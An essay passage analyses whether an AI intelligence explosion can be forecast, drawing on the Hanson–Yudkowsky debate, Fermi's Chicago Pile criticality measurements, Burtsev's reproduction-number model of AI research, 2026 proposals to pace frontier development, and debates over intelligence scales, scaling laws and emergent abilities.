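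MacKay also suspected that some events in the brain may be truly undetermined. He thought they would have little to do with choosing and would instead show up as "a new and unbidden idea". If he was right, chance enters AI research mostly through the content of people's ideas, which Popper thought nobody could know in advance.

### What the figures leave out

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. An engineer who doesn't know the position of any of them can still predict that halving the volume at a constant temperature will double the pressure, because almost every arrangement of the molecules with the same volume and temperature gives the same pressure.

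Forecasters describe AI laboratories in a similarly coarse way, by computing power, number of researchers and test scores, but here the missing details can change the outcome. Two laboratories might have identical figures even though one has just discovered a mistake in how everybody trains models. That discovery seems to me too small a detail to appear in any table of figures, but it could decide which laboratory is ahead a year later. In this sense AI progress is less determined than the behaviour of a gas, because the forecaster's description does not fix what happens next, even if the full state of the world does.

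In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a powerful new technology and a plan for using it to keep improving their tools. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. A forecaster who counted the team's skilled people and advanced equipment would have missed this dependence on a larger community.

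Some physical systems are harder to predict than a gas, though. Very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point. Two flasks of it at minus ten degrees and the same pressure may look identical, but one will freeze at once if a suitable speck of dust falls in. Physicists account for this by including the specks in their description of the system. AI forecasters could likewise include whatever factors turn out to matter, although they can't yet measure some of the candidates and have no agreed unit of intelligence.

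Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate in 2008 was largely about which description to use. Yudkowsky saw history as a series of processes that search for better designs. Natural selection improves animals, which hardly ever improve the process of natural selection itself. People improve their tools and their science, but the human brain, which does the improving, has stayed much the same. He called the unchanged part a "protected" level. An AI system able to redesign itself completely would have no protected level, and he expected growth after such a system appeared to look quite unlike growth before it.

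Hanson called this view "meta-level determinism" because it lets one feature of an innovation, how deeply it changes the process of improvement, determine how much it speeds up growth. He did not mean that Yudkowsky believed physics fixes the future. If the view were right, Hanson argued, the largest accelerations in history should follow the deepest changes. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two of them changed how evolution works. Humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by a similar amount, although on Yudkowsky's account the arrival of humans should have mattered far more. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson added that a system able to rewrite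 itself may not have the wisdom to do it well.

Yudkowsky replied that his view was "nothing as simple" as that, because the effect of an innovation also depends on how many further improvements it brings within reach and how much effort goes into searching for them. He added that deep changes are rare, so they explain only a little of the historical record. He also objected to measuring progress by population or output. For example, a new breed of wolf might hunt 20% better but need 10% more food. If the supply of prey is fixed, the breed could take over and leave fewer wolves than before. He argued that a list of growth rates describes what happened without identifying a cause.

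Hanson accepted that much more than depth matters, but asked what data supported the theory if the historical record didn't. I don't think either of them won the exchange, but Yudkowsky's reply did make his theory somewhat less predictive. A theory with several adjustable quantities fits the past more easily but predicts less about the future. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this, saying that he tried to use the theory only for easy questions, such as whether progress would stay smooth. That would rule out using it to predict the date of an explosion, which is a harder question.

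### When people act on the forecast

MacKay's problem is a practical one here because the people whose choices determine the pace of AI research read forecasts about it. A forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2028, for example, could turn out wrong because it persuaded governments to slow research down.

This began to happen on a small scale in 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) dates the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to 28 July. The letter eventually had 1,171 signatures from staff at leading AI companies. The signatories wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

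Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), partly because AI had been advancing so quickly since the summer. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the choices of developers and governments change the odds. He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. This would directly lengthen one round of the self-improvement loop.

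Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

A forecast can include such responses. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) does this using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the ones for waiting periods assume that companies apply the wait to every improved model.

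| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week training delay moves the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All these delays are small compared with the years separating different forecasts, so people's reactions to forecasts are not, so far, the reason the date is hard to predict.

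Some people argue for a stronger reaction. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the car should stop, because nobody in it knows where the edge is, and he compares Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international agreement. If governments followed that advice, their decision would affect the date more than any of the technical quantities in the model.

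Even then, publishing a forecast need not make it wrong. Economists showed in 1954 that MacKay's endless regress can converge when the prediction is a number and people respond to it gradually. Suppose the chance of an explosion before 2030 would be 60% if forecasters published a figure of zero, and each percentage point they add makes people cautious enough to lower the chance by 0.4 points. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 36%. Publishing 36% would put it at about 46%, publishing 46% would put it at about 42%, and further corrections would approach 43%, the forecast that remains correct after people react to it.

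This fails if people respond abruptly. A government might, for example, ban the research whenever the published chance is 50% or more. Say the true chance is 70% without a ban and 20% with one. Publishing 70% triggers the ban, which makes the figure too high, and publishing 20% avoids the ban, which makes it too low. No other single number works either. The forecaster can still publish both numbers, each with its condition, and let the government decide which one applies.

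A forecast can also hasten an intelligence explosion, because a company that expects a rival to start one next year may spend more and test less. The employees' letter describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone, so it isn't obvious whether an alarming forecast would delay an explosion or hasten it.

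## Is there a critical point, as in a nuclear reactor?

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor predicted its critical point to within about one layer of bricks. People who make the remaining argument against predictability, that nobody can detect a threshold until somebody has crossed it, often compare AI to a reactor. Since the physicists forecast the reactor's threshold before reaching it, it isn't obvious that the comparison supports the argument.

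### From Turing to the Chicago pile

Alan Turing compared machines to nuclear reactors in 1950, while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to. An idea given to such a machine would be like a neutron entering a pile of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction. The neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance would grow until it destroyed the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds respond with a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He offered no evidence that it could, and admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument.

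Turing was writing about ideas within a single mind. Yudkowsky applied the comparison to machines that improve themselves, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). His example was Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi's team. In his comparison, improvements produce further improvements as neutrons produce more neutrons. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, but grows if each leads to 1.0006 more. Because such a slight change can make the difference, steady progress in AI research might end in a sudden leap. Yudkowsky also warned against judging the speed of a self-improving AI by the speed of AI research. Physicists took years to build the pile, but events inside it happened at the speed of nuclear reactions.

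### How Fermi forecast the critical layer

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom usually releases two or three more. Some of these split other atoms, some escape from the pile, and some are absorbed by the graphite and impurities. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Making the pile bigger raises *k*, because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes.

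A pile with *k* below 1 is still active. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, and these act as a steady source. If the source adds *S* neutrons per generation, the pile contains *S* new ones, *kS* produced by the previous batch, *k*²*S* descended from the batch before that, and so on. The total is

*S* + *kS* + *k*²*S* + … = *S*/(1 − *k*).

The neutron level is therefore 2*S* when *k* is 0.5, 10*S* when *k* is 0.9 and 100*S* when *k* is 0.99. Because the curve keeps getting steeper, it is hard to judge by eye where the critical point lies, so physicists plot the inverse of the level, which is proportional to 1 − *k* and falls to zero as *k* reaches 1. They don't need to know the strength of the source. According to *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a US Department of Energy training handbook, operators compare each count with an earlier one. If the count has doubled, 1 − *k*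 has halved. If it took five layers of bricks to double the count, five more with the same effect on *k* will make the pile critical.

Fermi's team used this method as they built the pile. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near its centre, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made the foil. The count at the centre would rise with the square of the radius even if the materials had a multiplication factor of exactly 1, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the readings, some of which appear below. The last column shows where a straight line through each reading and the one in the row above would reach zero.

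| Layers built | Count per minute | Radius squared ÷ count | Critical layer on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

The straight-line forecasts all put the critical point too early, which is the safe direction for an error. The first is about eight layers too low, and they improve with each reading. Fermi drew a curve instead and put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The team stopped at the 57th, where *k* was about 1.0006 with all the neutron-absorbing strips removed.

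Fermi's team knew when to stop building because they kept measuring the pile itself. Theory and earlier experiments alone would have given a worse answer. Physicists began measuring *k* for uranium in July 1941 without knowing whether any arrangement could bring it above 1, according to DOE's *The First Reactor* (1982). Argonne, the national laboratory that grew out of the project, counts the final pile as the 31st. Even after all that practice, the team planned a larger pile than they needed. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that it became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had put the multiplication factor about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That error is at least five times the 0.0006 by which *k* exceeded 1 in the finished pile.

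On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor by pulling out the last control rod in steps. Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the pen would level off, and after a few minutes it levelled off there. That afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb".

It is possible to detect a threshold before crossing it. Fermi's team could do so because they could measure *k* while it was still below 1 and knew how the neutron count depended on it. It also helped that the neutron source was steady and that each layer changed *k* only slightly.

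### Why the reaction was slow

A splitting atom releases almost all its neutrons within about a ten-thousandth of a second. The fragments release the remaining 0.65% an average of ten seconds later. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calculates that without these delayed neutrons, the pile's *k* would have been only 0.9946. The chain reaction therefore needed the delayed neutrons to keep going, and it could grow only as fast as they arrived.

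Fermi reported that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the absorbing strips out. Yudkowsky says every two minutes, perhaps because Fermi also mentions a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. Physicists normally use that term for the time a quantity takes to grow 2.7-fold, which would make the doubling time a little over 80 seconds. At any of these rates, the operators had time to push a rod back in. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled about every tenth of a second.

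Growth is slowest just past the critical point. With one control rod a centimetre beyond its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. Someone watching the instruments for ten minutes would have seen the intensity rise by about 4% and might not have realised that the pile was supercritical.

AI research also has fast and slow feedback, since better software speeds up research much sooner than better hardware does. At first, self-improvement might amplify itself only with the help of hardware gains, so it would grow roughly as fast as hardware could be built. If software gains alone later became enough to sustain it, growth could speed up abruptly. Yudkowsky calls an AI system at that stage "prompt critical". Forecasters would then have two thresholds to predict, and governments would have much less time to react after the second.

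The length of a round also matters for Yudkowsky's figures of 0.9994 and 1.0006. After 1,000 rounds, a process with a factor of 0.9994 has shrunk to 0.55 times its original size, and one with a factor of 1.0006 has grown to 1.82 times. Doubling at 1.0006 takes about 1,155 rounds. That is about a tenth of a second if each round lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, but almost 290 years if each round involves three months of training a new model. Crossing the threshold produces sudden growth only if the factor then rises well above 1 or the rounds are very short.

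### What the comparison can support

Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that nuclear history contains two sudden changes that are easily confused. One is the jump in explosive power. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times. This happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and no reactions release an intermediate amount. Criticality doesn't explain the jump, because chemical explosives rely on chain reactions too. Yudkowsky's comparison is only about the other change, in how a single pile behaves as it becomes critical. Grace therefore warns against inferring from the history of the bomb that AI is likely to arrive abruptly.

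Robin Hanson made a more general point about comparisons in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", part of his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky. Every comparison ignores some details, and Hanson asked whether the remaining ones matter for the purpose at hand. A hammer and a mask may have similar textures and colours, which matters to someone choosing wall decorations but not to someone packing a toolbox. For AI, Hanson preferred the concepts economists use to study innovation and growth, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

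Yudkowsky replied that people can also predict from causes, without a similar case. Someone who knew how the poison in hemlock acts on the nerves could have predicted Socrates's death without having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky later presented the pile as an example of this kind of causal reasoning. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, he denies that he is arguing by analogy and describes the pile as a simple process to study before a more complicated one.

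By Hanson's test, the pile is relevant to whether a threshold exists, because in both uranium and AI research the output of one round is an input to the next, and any such process can either fade or grow. The pile is little help in estimating how far above 1 the factor for AI would go. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper leaves this open and describes three cases. If the factor is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which, for example, each further gain in ability requires exponentially more computing power. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If it is far above 1 and the rounds are short, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky hoped that researchers could work out which case to expect, but he didn't think they could predict when it would start, as Fermi had for the pile.

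The count in Fermi's pile rose almost 300-fold between the 15th and 54th layers, while the pile was still below the critical point. People tend to misremember this. Grace describes a pile in which little happens before the critical mass, and in 2008 Yudkowsky similarly expected the growth of a self-improving AI to be "flat (below a certain threshold)" and explosive above it. If AI research behaves as Fermi's pile did, feedback will have large, visible effects well before it can sustain itself.

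Even with good instruments, AI would be harder to forecast than a reactor because companies and AI systems look for ways around whatever is limiting them, whereas a heap of uranium, as Yudkowsky notes, doesn't try to push the control rod back out. A bottleneck that holds the factor below 1 this year may not do so next year.

### A reproduction number for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) replaces the comparison with a model that has its own version of *k*. The model covers the whole process of AI research, including the people in it. Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks, on a logarithmic scale, so every halving of the cost counts equally.

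In his model a small improvement has two effects. It makes later research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the next ones are harder. The reproduction number is the ratio of the two effects:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in capability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost, *χ* is the fraction of the benefit that survives review, testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly progress gets harder as capability rises. Suppose a 1% gain in capability would make later research 2% more productive, but only half of that benefit gets through, and the same gain makes further progress 0.8% harder. Then *R* is 0.5 × 2/0.8 = 1.25. If overworked reviewers let only 30% of the benefit through, *R* falls to 0.75, even though the AI systems are just as capable.

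To find the threshold, Burtsev asks what happens to a laboratory that gets slightly ahead of its expected path. If capability is rising at speed *v* and the lead is *ξ*, the lead changes at the rate

d*ξ*/d*t* = −*vσξ*(*t*) + *vχaξ*(*t* − *τ*).

The first term shrinks the lead, because the laboratory reaches the harder problems sooner. The second increases it, because the lead from one generation time *τ* earlier now produces better research. In the long run, the lead grows if *χa* is larger than *σ*, that is, if *R* is above 1, and fades if *R* is below 1. Economists' growth equations have a similar threshold in the returns to research, *r*.

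The speed *v* multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Extra money and chips can therefore speed up progress without bringing it closer to self-amplification, unless they also change the feedback or its losses. A laboratory can progress quickly while subcritical, or slowly while supercritical. The threshold also doesn't correspond to a particular level of intelligence. A company with modest models and an efficient way of using their results might be above it, while a rival with better models and a long queue for testing is below it.

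Growth is also hard to see at first, as it was in the pile. In Burtsev's model, a lead can grow by at most a factor of *R* per generation time, however much research is done. If *R* is 1.1 and the generation time is six months, doubling the lead takes at least 3.6 years. At the initial pace of research in Burtsev's simulations, it would take almost 90 years.

Those simulations use a scale from 0, today's capability, to 1, the limit of what current methods can achieve. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad competence at important tasks) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He assumes that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, based on surveys of experts. The results show how strongly the outcome depends on feedback, but he does not offer them as forecasts. The highest value of *R* in each row follows from his formulas.

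| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When *a* is 0.5, the process never becomes self-amplifying, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. When *a* is 3, *R* starts at 0.75, passes 1 at a capability of about 0.11 and drops below 1 again at about 0.30. This supercritical period ends well before AGI, yet AGI arrives 11 years early. A government that waited until AGI to watch for self-amplification would miss it entirely.

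The decline in *R* comes from Burtsev's assumption that research gets much harder near the limit of current methods. A new method could raise the limit and start another supercritical period. The model can't predict such a discovery, so Popper's argument about new ideas still applies.

### Two laboratories

Improvements also pass between laboratories through publications, shared software, and people who change jobs. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can be supercritical together even if each would be subcritical on its own.

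Suppose two laboratories, A and B, make improvements in rounds. In the next round, each unit of improvement leads to 0.7 units in the same laboratory and 0.4 units in the other. Laboratory A makes a discovery worth 100 units.

| Round | A, if isolated | A, if linked | B, if linked | Linked total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 2 | 49 | 65 | 56 | 121 |
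| 3 | 34 | 68 | 65 | 133 |
| 10 | 3 | 130 | 130 | 259 |

If the laboratories are isolated, the effect of the discovery almost disappears within ten rounds. If they are linked, the total grows by 10% a round, because each unit produces 0.7 units in its own laboratory and 0.4 in the other, or 1.1 altogether. An auditor who studied only the loop inside each laboratory would find a reproduction number of 0.7 in both and wrongly conclude that the industry was subcritical.

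The laboratories needn't be equal. If each is subcritical alone, they are supercritical together when the product of the two transfers is larger than the product of the two shortfalls from 1. For example, if A keeps 0.8 and B keeps 0.6, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, whose product is 0.08. Transfers of 0.5 in one direction and 0.3 in the other have a product of 0.15, which is larger, so the pair is supercritical.

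In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, a group of closed laboratories takes 6.1 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, while a group of open laboratories with strong transfers takes 2.8 years with 20% less research effort. Secrecy might therefore delay a collective onset, but it would also make the transfers harder for an outsider to measure.

### The missing measurement

Burtsev acknowledges that nobody has directly estimated the strength of the feedback or the rate at which research gets harder. He chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The threshold in his model therefore depends on assumed values, and the model does not measure how close AI research is to it.

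In Burtsev's model, accelerating progress would show that *R* is above 1 if research inputs stayed constant and the feedback had no delay. But companies keep adding chips and staff, which also speed up progress. Suppose progress becomes 50% faster in a year. If the added inputs would have made it 40% faster by themselves, feedback is more than offsetting the growing difficulty and *R* is above 1. If they would have made it 60% faster, *R* is below 1. A modest error in estimating the effect of the inputs can therefore put the estimate of *R* on the wrong side of 1.

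A laboratory could instead try to imitate Fermi's inverse count, treating human ideas as the steady source and AI-driven improvements as the later generations. *k* would be 0.5 if total progress settled at twice what people would achieve alone, and 0.9 if it settled at ten times that amount. But companies keep hiring, so the source isn't steady. The total also needs many rounds to settle, and *k* may change before it does. Fermi could approach the critical point by withdrawing a control rod a few inches at a time, and could push it back in. A new AI model might raise *k* from 0.8 to 1.2 in one step, in which case the last reading before the threshold would give little warning. Statistical warning signs that don't require a value for *k* would have the same problem.

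Even a well-tested theory can omit something important. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test that released three times the expected energy. The designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the forms of lithium in the bomb, would not contribute. The same page attributes Fermi's safety to his understanding of chain reactions and argues that people understand AI far less well. In an imagined dialogue, a scientist argues that disagreement about where the threshold lies is a reason to stop adding bricks. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the threshold will remain impossible to locate. Fermi's group didn't know in July 1941 whether they could get *k* above 1 either, and they found out by measuring it.

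Reactor physicists could count neutrons because one neutron is much like another. In AI research, one improvement may cut the cost of training by 1% while another gives a model better judgement about which experiments to run. There is no agreed way to work out how many improvements of the first kind equal one of the second.

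## Can intelligence be measured and budgeted like energy?

Physicists once had no common measure for movement and heat, much as AI researchers have none for different kinds of improvement. In the 1840s, James Joule let falling weights turn a paddle in a tank of water and measured how much the water warmed. In modern figures, a kilogram falling 427 metres releases enough energy to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. This ratio doesn't depend on the design of the paddle, so physicists can measure the energy of movement and heat in the same unit, the joule.

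The total amount of energy also never changes, so people can draw up an energy budget for a process without understanding how it works. A roller-coaster car that starts from rest at a height of 45 metres can't exceed about 30 metres per second at the bottom, whatever the shape of the track. A gap in the budget can reveal something unknown. When certain atomic nuclei decayed, the emitted electrons carried less energy than the nuclei had lost. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried the rest, and physicists detected it in 1956.

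Intelligence, unlike energy, isn't conserved. A company can copy a model onto a second set of chips and have two working models without taking anything from the first. AI researchers credit better algorithms with whatever progress extra computing power doesn't explain, which resembles how Pauli inferred an unseen particle from the energy missing in beta decay. But no conservation law requires the contributions to AI progress to add up, so the remainder might also come from better data or a flaw in the test.

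People can budget for computing. A data centre with a gigawatt of power could run roughly 670,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, allowing 1,500 watts for each chip and its share of the cooling. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in 100 days. Running them faster could multiply that total by two and a half at most. But nobody has a budget for the gains from better software, which could produce a much more capable model with the same number of operations.

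### One order, many scales

Measuring intelligence would start with ranking AI systems. In Forethought's 2026 paper on the dynamics of explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that nobody has agreed on a ranking. Companies usually compare the share of test tasks each model solves. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is instead the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On his view, a lower-scoring model might be the more intelligent one if it had learned from far less data.

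Even if people agreed on how to rank systems by intelligence, they would still have to choose a scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has odds of winning of 10^(*D*/400) to 1, ignoring draws. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Its odds multiply by about 1.8 every year, reaching 10 to 1 after four years and 100 to 1 after eight. Its progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and nothing about chess makes one description more correct than the other.

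The same can happen with any test score. In the table below, system A's success rate on a set of tasks rises by 2.5 percentage points a year, while system B's failure rate halves every year.

| Year | A: success rate | A: tasks per failure | B: success rate | B: tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92.5% | 13 | 95% | 20 |
| 2 | 95% | 20 | 97.5% | 40 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40 | 98.75% | 80 |
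| 4 | 100% | infinite | 99.4% | 160 |

By success rate, A improves steadily and B slows down. By tasks per failure, A accelerates to infinity and B grows exponentially.

Ord calls an infinity like A's a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. Similarly, system A's infinity means only that it has stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks. Ord warns that METR's widely used "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, could become infinite in the same way while the systems still lacked other abilities, such as creativity.

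The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had made a similar point about chess in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He and Shane Legg had also defined a universal measure of intelligence from 0 to 1. An agent's score is its expected performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The score gives both an order and a scale, but nobody can compute it exactly. It also can't explode, because it can't exceed 1, though Hutter notes that a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agents survive.

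The scales people use are more modest. On the research group Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months later, scores 158.6. The zero and the size of a point are conventions, as on the Celsius scale, so a 6% higher score doesn't mean the newer model is 6% more intelligent. Early thermometers had a related defect. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agreed at 0 and 50 degrees could disagree at 25. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance. Intelligence may one day have such a scale too, but it would need a theory that nobody has yet.

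Some statements about growth stay true when the scale changes. If a quantity grows without limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm. If AI systems once took two years to get from one level to another and could now do it in one, that is true on every scale that keeps the levels in the same order. An intelligence explosion is defined by a similar comparison of times, but research doesn't pass through the same levels twice. To estimate how long this year's progress would have taken at the old pace, a forecaster has to extend that pace to levels nobody had reached, and the result depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent rise from 1 to 2 in the last year of purely human research, and from 2 to 4 in the first year with AI help. The second year then contains two years of old progress if measured by odds, but exactly one if measured by Elo.

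### Inside and outside

Hutter also asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds in a simulated world whose computers keep getting faster. If the extra speed goes equally to the minds and their surroundings, the inhabitants notice no change in themselves and only see the real world slow down. If the speed rises towards a finite-time singularity, they live through an endless future before a fixed date on human calendars. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society might.

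Outside observers see the software minds speed up until they become too fast to follow. For a while the observers can record events and replay them slowly, falling further behind. Later they can measure only bulk properties, such as heat. Intercepting messages wouldn't help, since perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter concluded that an explosion of intelligence, as opposed to speed, might be unobservable from inside or outside.

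This argument's claim about insiders depends on everything speeding up together, which doesn't happen in an AI company. If an agent starts working ten times as fast, it could do what used to take thirty months while it waits for a three-month training run. It also has to wait for chip deliveries and for answers from people. Outsiders can check a proof or test a drug without following the reasoning that produced it. Hutter may well be right about the late stages of an explosion, but outsiders would still have plenty to observe at the onset.

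### The nearest thing to a law

AI has one quantity with a proper unit and a fairly reliable equation, which is the loss of a language model. The model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct fragment. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is 4 in this example because the model does as well as someone guessing among four equally likely fragments.

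Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law, which in slightly different notation is

*L* = *E* + *u*/*p*^α + *v*/*d*^β.

*L* is the loss, *p* is the number of adjustable weights in the model and *d* is the amount of training text. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody's next word is completely predictable. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the equation to models they have trained. The computing power needed for training is proportional to *p* × *d*. If α and β are both one third, which is close to published estimates, the avoidable part of the loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of computing power. Halving it therefore takes 64 times as much computing power, and quartering it takes 4,096 times as much.

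Curves like this have held over more than seven orders of magnitude of computing power, and they let OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss. But unlike the conservation of energy, they depend on how people train the models. The two best-known studies, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about whether a growing budget should go mainly into more weights or equally into weights and text. Lourie and colleagues trained small models, of 4 million to 34 million weights, with many different settings. With only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, but with 256 they found one that correctly predicted the loss of a model about eight times larger than any used in the fit. Much further beyond the fitted sizes, separate samples of their data gave very different values for *E*.

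A fitted curve also doesn't predict changes of method. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still thinks loss is the best common measure, and his *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study, is more cautious. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training. But loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

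### From loss to abilities

Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. It calls these abilities "emergent" and argues that they could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights could hardly add three-digit numbers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design, but Google later trained a model of the same general design with 540 billion weights, and it did much better than chance.

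*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the scoring. If a model has a chance *p* of getting each digit right, and an answer counts only if all *n* digits are right, its score is roughly *p*ⁿ. A smooth rise in *p* produces a sudden rise in the score when *n* is large.

| Chance of getting one step right | All of 5 steps right | All of 20 steps right | All of 100 steps right |
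|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps in scores became smooth curves. When they used more test questions, they found that small models occasionally got the whole answer right. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

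Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that loss on some of these tasks improved before the scores did, but objected that this didn't show how large a model had to be for its scores to rise.

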